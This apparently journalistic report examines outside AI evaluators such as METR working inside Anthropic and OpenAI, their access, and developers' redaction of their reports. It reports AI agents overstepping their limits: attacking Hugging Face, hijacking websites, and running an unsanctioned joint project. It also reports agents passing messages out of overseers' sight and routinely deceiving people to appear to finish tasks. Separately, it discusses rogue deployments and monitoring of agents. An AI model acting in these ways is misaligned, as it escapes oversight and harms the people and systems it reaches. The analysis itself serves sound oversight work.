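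Only the attack on Hugging Face has led to a published report by people who had no part in the incident and could read the company's private records. If METR completes the reviews that Anthropic and AISI have announced, considerably more incidents will have such a report, but METR will have written all of them.

Disclosure has mostly been quick once a company or evaluator decided that something was wrong. It has been slow when nobody was looking for problems, and Anthropic's January incident stayed hidden because no one searched for it until OpenAI's announcement in July. The table omits anything that developers have found but not disclosed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions "a host of other sites" that OpenAI's agents had hijacked besides the German wiki.

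Volunteers have filled some of the gap without anyone's permission. In *Edition 14* of his newsletter, the journalist Hakan (2026) describes Swarmchasers, an online group whose members look for traces of AI agents on the open web. One member, known as Boyd, identified mlflow-ui as the malicious package that Anthropic had described in July without naming. He posted this on 6 September, and Hakan confirmed it. Public traces like these can show that an agent was at work and sometimes whose it was, but only the developer or the evaluator that ran the test has the agent's instructions and reasoning.

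## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

METR's investigators reached OpenAI's offices 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, on terms they had agreed that same day. An embedded evaluator, who is employed by an outside organisation but works inside the developer with access to its internal systems, would already have been there. Six METR employees have worked at Anthropic this way since October 2026. They are much better placed than visitors to notice an incident and find its cause. But Anthropic does not appear to have promised to tell them about incidents, and six people can examine only a small part of what a large developer does.

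### How access grew

METR had very little access in its first work with developers, around the release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI let the team test several early versions of GPT-4, but not the final one, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. The team also could not fine-tune the model, and this further training might have revealed abilities that ordinary testing missed. Confidentiality agreements covered all of METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic. METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, so its testers could not have told the public about a serious incident. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a release, and METR later asked people not to call this work an audit or meaningful oversight.

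By October 2025 METR was also checking developers' arguments. Anthropic had begun to write reports on how its models might cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging the company's own work, and it gave METR unpublished material to help it review them. METR's *Updates* lists five such reviews between 28 October 2025 and 5 November 2026. In one report Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

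A reviewer of this kind still starts from a document the company wrote. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing of the company's reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR acknowledged after its first review that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

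METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, went further because METR chose the questions and wrote the assessment itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information, such as how they used those models in their own work. None of the companies had the right to approve publication, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

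METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran a joint project for days without OpenAI's knowledge, though they were not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had launched them itself.

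The 44 incidents in the survey came from public documents, cheating in METR's own tests, and cases that companies reported to METR privately. METR rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and what it did to avoid detection. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped to finish, or appear to finish, the work. It knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

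METR could include only internal incidents that the companies knew about and chose to report. A survey of February and March also goes out of date quickly. By the time METR's report appeared, OpenAI's agents had begun leaving one another messages.

During the same project, a METR researcher spent about three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise separately from the survey. The researcher's internal access was limited to one task and a fixed period.

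### The commitments of September 2026

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow AI development, and wrote that every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

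Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the details in Amodei's essay. Evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers, direct access to employees, and the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could also publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent, a stronger term than Amodei's "ongoing". Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

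Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He did not give a date or name an evaluator.

On 18 September, Anthropic named its first partner, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will test models and their safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In September, then, Anthropic had committed to the principle but was still vague about nearly everything an investigator would need to know.

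### The arrangement at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

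METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

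SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic has not said what access or publication rights Faculty has, but CNA reports that all the partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights. Faculty, which Anthropic announced as an embedded evaluator a month before METR, may therefore have much less freedom than that term suggests. Readers told that a developer has "embedded evaluators" should ask what those evaluators can see and publish.

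Even METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). Each exclusion has an obvious justification but could also obstruct an investigation.

AI agents can misbehave when customers use them, as well as during a developer's tests. If transcripts from a customer's agent count as customer data, METR's team could study an incident in Anthropic's tests in detail but learn little about a similar one at a customer.

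Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. Lawyers usually get involved quickly after a serious incident, as they did at OpenAI. Evaluators should still be able to read the original transcripts and logs, but they might not see the company's frankest analysis of who knew what if staff wrote it for the lawyers.

METR concluded in May that the leading models could not do long reasoning without writing it down, and that conclusion depended on their architecture. If a future Anthropic model could do more of its reasoning unseen, its transcripts would be weaker evidence of motive, and METR's team would need to know that. Anthropic could tell METR about the architecture under a separate agreement, or METR could test how well the model performs hard tasks without written reasoning, although such tests would probably be less conclusive.

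### What presence adds to an investigation

The best argument for embedding evaluators is that people inside a company often know about a problem long before outsiders do. About six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff had seen messages that agents sent to one another. A resident evaluator who heard about the messages could have asked how often agents sent them and which models were involved. An outsider might have missed the messages' importance, as OpenAI's managers did, but someone whose whole job was looking for such signs would have had a better chance of recognizing it.

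Even on three short visits, METR's investigators heard from OpenAI's researchers about earlier message boards, which were outside the agreed questions. A team that works near the same researchers for months should hear much more, including about events that nobody has decided to disclose. The employees who spoke to Reuters about the German wiki might have told an embedded team first, if they had trusted it.

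That trust depends on conditions that developers may not want to grant. Companies fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals, and The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion was to have the developer's employees watch embedded teams as they work. An employee who wants to raise a problem that managers are ignoring will not do it in front of these observers. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews may be more useful than laptops for learning about undisclosed incidents.

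Working inside the company also lets evaluators follow up on what they find. METR's visitors lost access to OpenAI's records before they had checked everything they wanted to, whereas a resident team can go back to the records the next day. The team can also ask a test's designer why they built it that way, which can't be learned from a transcript.

Third, embedded evaluators can examine events outside the dates a company would choose for an inquiry. Anthropic says they can observe models during training and follow decisions about how to build and release them. Investigators who have seen a model's behaviour change during training have a far better chance of explaining it than those who first encounter the model in transcripts of an attack. They also know how the model ordinarily behaves, so they can judge whether an incident was exceptional.

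Evaluators working inside the company might even save evidence. A team already on site could at least have asked to run experiments on HPIM under secure conditions before OpenAI deactivated it. Judging by Anthropic's reruns of its own models, those experiments would probably have been valuable.

It is too early to say how much of this happens in practice. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR said its report would openly describe the scope, access and limitations of its work. METR's inquiry into the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July and September began earlier, under a separate agreement, so even a very good report on those incidents would not show what the embedded team can do.

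### No known duty to report incidents

Amodei's essay includes reporting incidents in the evaluators' role, and Anthropic has said it can't veto METR's findings about them. These promises cover what evaluators may tell the public, but the terms Anthropic has published don't require it to tell the evaluators when an incident occurs. Anthropic encourages employees to share information, but a manager who kept quiet about an incident would apparently not break any rule of the arrangement.

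The lack of a duty matters less when METR's evaluators have internal access, because they can read incident logs and staff discussions themselves instead of asking Anthropic for every document. But a large company has many internal channels, and a newcomer can easily miss the one where engineers are discussing an escaped agent. If Anthropic restricts information about an incident to a small group of staff for security reasons, evaluators with the same access as the risk assessment team might not see it.

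A reporting duty would be easy to add. Anthropic and METR could agree on a list of events that Anthropic must report to METR within a few days, such as an agent reaching a real system outside its test. METR could then say in each report whether, as far as it knew, Anthropic had met the deadline. Employees would also have a clear reason to speak up, because they would be following a company rule rather than deciding on their own to involve an outsider.

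The rule would not help with incidents the company has missed, such as the January break-in, which Anthropic did not notice until August. Finding such incidents requires people to search for them.

### Six people

Critics focused on the size of the team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that evaluators with employee-level access also have as much to read as an employee, and that a team that must get through risk reviews, training records and test results while designing its own tests will spend most of its time keeping up. In his experience, security auditors find real problems in the areas they examine, and clients then wrongly assume that the rest is fine. He would treat METR's work as a pilot and wants Anthropic to expand the team as its models become more capable.

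Krell is right about the volume. When Anthropic searched its records for further incidents, a first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts. If METR's six people each checked 50 every working day, they would get through about 69,000 in a year, less than 1% of the total. AI agents could read the rest, but people would still have to check their work. A random sample of a few hundred transcripts would be enough to estimate how often common kinds of misbehaviour occur, but it would almost certainly miss something as rare as the four break-ins Anthropic found among 481 million transcripts.

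He is less convincing if he means that a small team is hardly worth having. Six people who know whom to ask may find a serious problem faster than sixty who have only transcripts. In the same article John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard among companies building the most advanced models. The two views are compatible, because a small team can make it much more likely that someone outside the company learns of a serious incident, even if the lack of a report from that team is poor evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

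Extending the arrangement would be harder, because placing six people at each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would take 30 of METR's roughly 35 staff. METR might also be unable to share people between companies. According to The Indian Express, another measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time.

Barnes describes a shortage of researchers, but METR reported in the summer that it had hired excellent ones, including some from top PhD programmes, thanks to strong interest from candidates. Both can be true if demand for METR's work has grown faster than its staff. Before 2026, METR staff had argued that developers' reluctance to share information limited their work more than a shortage of staff did. At Anthropic, staffing may now be the greater limit.

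Other evaluators could do some of this work, and Anthropic is in early discussions with several, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Few of these evaluators have METR's experience of investigating why a model behaved as it did, so at first they would probably be more useful for testing safeguards or reviewing particular risks.

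Confidentiality also reduces what each evaluator can contribute. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which limits information to a small group within METR. These rules are necessary because thieves could also reach a developer's secrets through its outside evaluators. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But colleagues who cannot see the evidence cannot check an evaluator's reasoning, and METR may find it harder to notice when two developers have had the same kind of incident. It could compare four companies in May because the same project received information from all of them.

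### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is legal power. US federal law allows examiners to look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the agencies that employ them can order a bank to change its practices. The bank cannot send the examiners away, or switch to another agency's staff because it dislikes their last report. METR's team has only the access Anthropic gives it, and can do little about a refusal except make it public.

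Bank examiners also work in larger teams, and their agencies move them between banks every few years so that they do not become too attached to one. Krell points out that they can also draw on decades of experience with the same kind of examination. METR has nothing comparable, and it could hardly rotate its staff at present because it has few people to replace them. A developer would also be uneasy about an evaluator who came straight from a competitor, and anyone rotated out would take months of knowledge about the company's systems with them.

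METR can publish its findings, subject to redactions, which gives it one advantage over US bank supervisors. Those supervisors normally keep their examination reports secret, so the public has to trust that they act on what they find. Publication is a weaker sanction than a regulator's order, but it may be a serious one for a company that markets itself on safety and hopes to list on the stock market.

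Even so, bank supervision shows that examiners can have free access to a company's offices while dangerous activity goes on somewhere they are not watching. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades by its London office, although one federal agency alone had about 65 examiners based at the bank. That was more than ten times as many people as METR had at Anthropic, and the examiners also had legal powers, but they did not prevent the loss.

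Resident supervisors may also come to share the company's view, a problem economists call regulatory capture. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why its supervisors had not done more. Supervisors described a culture too deferential to banks, and one said he had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

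METR's team is exposed to some of the same pressures. Its members work near Anthropic's staff every day, depend on their goodwill for information, and share their interest in AI safety. Even if they remain honest, they might accept an engineer's explanation that they would have questioned in an email from a stranger, or decide that pursuing a doubtful incident is not worth damaging a good relationship. METR's disagreement with Anthropic's risk report in May is reassuring, but the reviewers were not embedded at the company.

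METR could reduce this risk by rotating its evaluators, starting with one or two people at a time as it grows. It could also have a colleague who has never worked at Anthropic review the team's conclusions, though Anthropic would have to let that person see the evidence. An easier safeguard would be for the team to record its first impression of each incident before talking to the staff involved, then explain in its report why it changed its mind.

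### The other developers

OpenAI has come closest to following Anthropic. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, a fixed-term project similar to the exercise at Anthropic in the spring. By late November OpenAI did not appear to have announced a resident team or published terms for one. In September it had said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. That makes sense for a test of one model but suits embedded evaluators less well, because their main purpose is to pursue problems that nobody anticipated.

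Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators by then either. Google and Meta had shown some openness by taking part in METR's survey. xAI is among the companies that have given METR access to models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's essay, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not back any specific policy.

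All three signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic says signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could honour that pledge by hiring a firm to review its paperwork once a year. The accord is also voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that developers still largely control what outsiders see and which risks they investigate.

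*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five elements for a law on the most advanced AI, including embedded evaluators. Such a law could force reluctant developers to admit evaluators. It could also require developers to report incidents to those evaluators, which Anthropic's arrangement does not seem to do.

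## Who decides what the investigators may publish?

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR study some of its most closely guarded data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but outsiders can't check many of them. How much weight readers should give such a report depends on what the developer had the right to remove and what the evaluator had the right to tell readers about the removals.

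### How much control a developer can keep

A publication veto is the strongest right because it lets a developer stop a report from appearing at all. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic held a veto over their work for METR and a right to redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither. Even an unused veto can influence a report, since evaluators who want to publish have a reason to avoid sentences that might provoke the company. If a developer does block a report and the evaluator has promised confidentiality, the public may never learn that the report existed. Readers who see only mild reviews might then be unable to tell whether the company is careful or has blocked the harsher ones.

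A general redaction right lets the developer remove any non-public information. This can be almost as restrictive as a veto, because an investigation of a company's internal records consists almost entirely of non-public information, and the developer could cut the report down to little more than its title and terms. The evaluator can still publish what remains, so the public learns that an investigation took place.

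If the agreement limits redaction to named categories, the evaluator may publish everything outside them. Anthropic accepted such a limit for METR's embedded team. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can still remove. How well the limit protects the evaluator depends on how the categories are defined. "Architecture" might mean only a model's internal design, but a cautious company lawyer could interpret it to include much of how Anthropic builds the model.

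An evaluator may also have the right to disclose that something has been removed. The developer can still remove material, but the disclosure makes doing so more embarrassing and lets readers know where to be careful. METR's team at Anthropic can publicly challenge redactions and, according to UA.News, can also describe the kind of information removed, as long as it does not reveal the information itself.

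### How a redaction summary statement works

METR discloses removals from its reports in redaction summary statements. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR first gave OpenAI a private report, and OpenAI decided which non-public information had to be removed. They then tried to agree on wording to describe each removal.

In the statement, METR wrote that, "except where explicitly noted", OpenAI had removed no additional information important to its conclusions. This means that METR noted any important removals in the text, so readers have to look for those notes to know whether OpenAI removed anything important.

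METR's private report included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, with angle brackets around passages whose meaning it wasn't sure of. OpenAI also removed some figures about the length of the transcripts and part of the name that one agent had chosen for itself. METR calls this agent PHASEONE[big]. It was the organiser with the unusually large budget, so the missing part of its name presumably showed how large the budget was.

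Paraphrases weaken a report about motives because readers can't check whether METR interpreted ambiguous passages correctly. But the limit of thirty excerpts probably did less harm than it seems. METR's investigators chose the excerpts from about 1,300 very long transcripts, and even a hundred chosen excerpts would not have shown how typical they were.

The redaction statement also doesn't cover all of the editing, so it can be accurate even if other edits softened the report. OpenAI gave METR feedback beyond the redactions, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR stands by its conclusions, but it admits that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to deter other companies.

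"Important" means important to METR's conclusions, and a detail that made no difference to METR's account of the agents' motives might still matter a great deal to an insurer or a regulator. Readers cannot see the missing material, so they have to trust METR's judgement of what mattered. One reason to trust that judgement is that the developer and METR's own staff know what the company removed, so a false statement would be risky for METR. The procedure also gives the developer a reason to cooperate, because if it refuses to accept any description of an important gap, METR can announce that on the first page.

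METR disclosed redactions less prominently in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. It mentioned them in a note on independence and said that they had not affected its conclusions. METR's Lucas Sato later listed them in a comment on the forum LessWrong. They included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI.

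### When the company redacts its own report

METR has also examined redactions that Anthropic made to its own documents. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It again supplied an unredacted text for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which discusses what Anthropic removed from the public version. Checking redactions this way takes little effort and is useful, because an outsider who has read both versions can tell the public whether the redactions hide anything that would change the argument.

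Outside review of redactions works only if the company includes the evidence in the unredacted report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research, and a staff survey, and it gave only a summary of the results. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out.

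METR (2026) concluded that the survey's results were poor evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Readers who had only a summary of the results would have found these problems much harder to see, and a redaction statement would not have alerted them.

### METR's engagements in 2026

The table compares five publications for which METR disclosed how the developers used their redaction rights.

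| METR publication | Developer's rights | What the developer removed | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, 19 May (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI) | Could redact, but had no right to approve publication | Material noted in the report | Nothing else important was missing |
| Hugging Face investigation, 26 August (OpenAI) | Could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | More than 70 verbatim excerpts, some figures and other details | Nothing else important was missing |
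| Review of misalignment section, 20 October (Anthropic) | Could veto publication and redact any part | Nothing | Minor changes after feedback; conclusions unchanged |
| Assessment of AI-accelerated research, 5 November (Anthropic) | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | A table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss |
| Review of automated research section, 5 November (Anthropic) | Could redact any non-public information | Material described in the review | METR described every removal important to its conclusions |

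Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, over which it had its strongest rights, but removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment, over which its rights were weaker. This is probably because the two contained very different material. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and wrote it solely from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had little new evidence for the company to worry about. The lack of removals is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would have let them publish a damaging discovery.

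METR published the October review five days after Anthropic announced that METR's embedded team could publish without approval, but the reviewers had begun under the older terms and did not have the new team's access. Two organisations can have several agreements in force at once, so readers have to check each METR report to find out which rights applied to it.

### The assessment of 5 November

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It wanted to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether some shortage would soon slow progress. These are safety questions because dangerous abilities could appear with little warning if AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI.

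*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's description of its access to Anthropic. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained models and used computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance, but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR considers them the company's best-informed people on the subject and found their help valuable, but relying on them made METR more dependent on Anthropic's view of its own data. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic decided which parts to make public.

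The main published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's models rose on the index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year brings about as much improvement as 23 months did before. The ends of the interval correspond to 18 and nearly 34 months.

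METR's overall judgement is less precise. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could be too low if the automation of research is still speeding up.

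Anthropic had published its own figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October, according to the Indian Express. thezvi points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. A single jump would be much less worrying than a lasting change of pace, and the best evidence for a lasting change comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test without its permission.

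### The conclusions that readers cannot check

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from the most obvious explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training. Readers would need Anthropic's confidential records to confirm this.

The same is true of AI's contribution. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stresses that this figure is uncertain. The published evidence for it is not strong. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster company. The material that persuaded METR is therefore probably among what Anthropic removed.

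Whether the acceleration will continue is the most consequential question in the assessment, and the one readers are least able to judge. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks, so readers have only the conclusion.

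Readers do have some indirect evidence, though. METR's researchers had thought that a substantial acceleration would be surprising, and thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Investigators who change their minds after seeing the data are more persuasive than those who find what they expected. thezvi also infers that METR's case is stronger than it was allowed to show. That may be true, but the hidden evidence may have been richer than the published evidence without being any clearer. METR writes that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. Most of the people who worked on the project, but not all, agreed with the estimate of a doubling.

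METR itself concludes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. This disclosure is more candid than the one in the Hugging Face report, where the gaps were much smaller, and it shows that the statement can include bad news. But telling readers that evidence is missing does not help them reach an independent view.

### METR's disagreement with the public risk report

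On the same day, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had issued the risk report in August, and METR had also read a private version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had recently revised this threshold, according to the list of policy changes in its *Risk Report* (2026).

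In the public version of its report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

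Anthropic's public sentence was a defensible summary of its central estimate, but it left out nearly all the doubt. A reader in August would reasonably have concluded that the company was clearly below 2, when its own staff thought it might well be above. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR's overall view was that the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

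These figures measure something different from METR's 1.9. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's figure compares recent progress with past progress. Many things other than AI could have changed at the company between those two periods.

The review is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its redaction right to silence criticism. Anthropic could have classed everything in the private report as non-public information, which would have prevented METR from telling readers how the two versions differed. Instead, METR, which had access to the private version, told the public that it considered the company's published account too low. Such a disclosure is probably the most useful thing an outside reviewer can provide under these terms, and METR could make it without publishing details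 a competitor would want.

### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied to METR the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement. He accepts that Anthropic removed a lot and that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argues that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would have revealed commercially sensitive information and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would have worsened the dangers METR was studying. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision, though the company is still weighing it.

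The second reason is serious. If a public report showed which techniques had doubled a company's pace, competitors could read it and copy them. Withholding those details is also consistent with Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. But secrecy that slows competitors also protects Anthropic's lead, and KSL reports that the company was preparing what could be the largest stock market listing ever. Both motives are reasons to remove the same passages, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

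McCandlish's argument also justifies hiding the causes of the speed-up better than it justifies hiding the speed-up's size or how certain anyone can be about it. METR says the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of both. Some of these figures might still help a competitor, for example by showing which investments pay off. Without seeing them, a reader can't judge whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

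A second organisation could read the full report in confidence and publish its own opinion of METR's reasoning. thezvi accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but wants Congress to obtain the full text. Anthropic could also release the evidence later, since technical secrets lose value quickly in this industry. If METR published a digital fingerprint of the full report now, readers could confirm in a year or two that nobody had changed the text. Only the second organisation's review might help people who need to make decisions about AI policy this winter.

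Anthropic has promised its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands in relation to its safety policy, which could fill some of the gaps. But Anthropic would again choose the evidence, and the difference between the two August reports is a reason for an outsider to read the private version of that analysis too.

### The negotiations over publication in October

Evaluators were worried about such restrictions before the November reports appeared. In a story about Anthropic's 15 October announcement, also carried by CNA, Reuters described concern among researchers and evaluators that leading developers could gain too much influence over independent reviews by restricting publication and controlling access to sensitive information. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Reuters had reported in advance that the arrangement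 would involve "editorial control" to keep confidential information from getting out.

This seems to contradict Amodei's promise in September that evaluators could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The two are consistent if the promise covers opinions and the control covers confidential facts. But the freedom to publish an opinion is less useful when the opinion depends on those facts. In November, METR could publish its opinion that AI had roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, but not most of its best reasons for thinking so.

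METR published its own principles on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Besides private staff interviews, it wanted the right to disclose whether a developer has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends significantly on what the developer removed. METR distinguishes this minimum from transparency about the evidence, which would let the public assess it, compare it with other sources and reach their own conclusions. It concedes that the November assessment does not achieve this second kind of transparency.

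The minimum is worth having, and a developer that intends to behave reasonably loses little by accepting it. It would have exposed a report in which a company had removed the basis for a reassuring conclusion. But it does not limit how much a company can remove, as Anthropic demonstrated three weeks later while fully complying with it.

The terms for METR's embedded team do contain such a limit, and the November report might have been very different under them. Anthropic removed information from that report that could help other developers go faster, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Little of that looks like customer data or legally privileged material, and only some could be about model architecture. Under a narrow reading of those categories, METR could have published much of what is now missing. McCandlish stresses that the November work began well before the embedded arrangement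 and is separate from it, so there has not yet been a comparable test of the new terms.

Anthropic might also have responded to such a limit by showing METR less. It gave access that METR calls unprecedented, knowing it could redact whatever it liked afterwards. A developer that can't redact a fact before publication has a stronger reason to withhold it from the evaluator. Withheld information is harder to disclose as a gap, because the evaluator may not know it exists.

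## Can evaluators be independent of the companies that choose them?

A developer that has given up control over what an evaluator publishes can still choose a different evaluator next time, or none at all. It may also pay the evaluator's fees, or employ friends and former colleagues of the people who assess it. METR takes no money from developers, but it can't investigate them unless they give it access, and some of its staff are close to people at the companies.

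### Money

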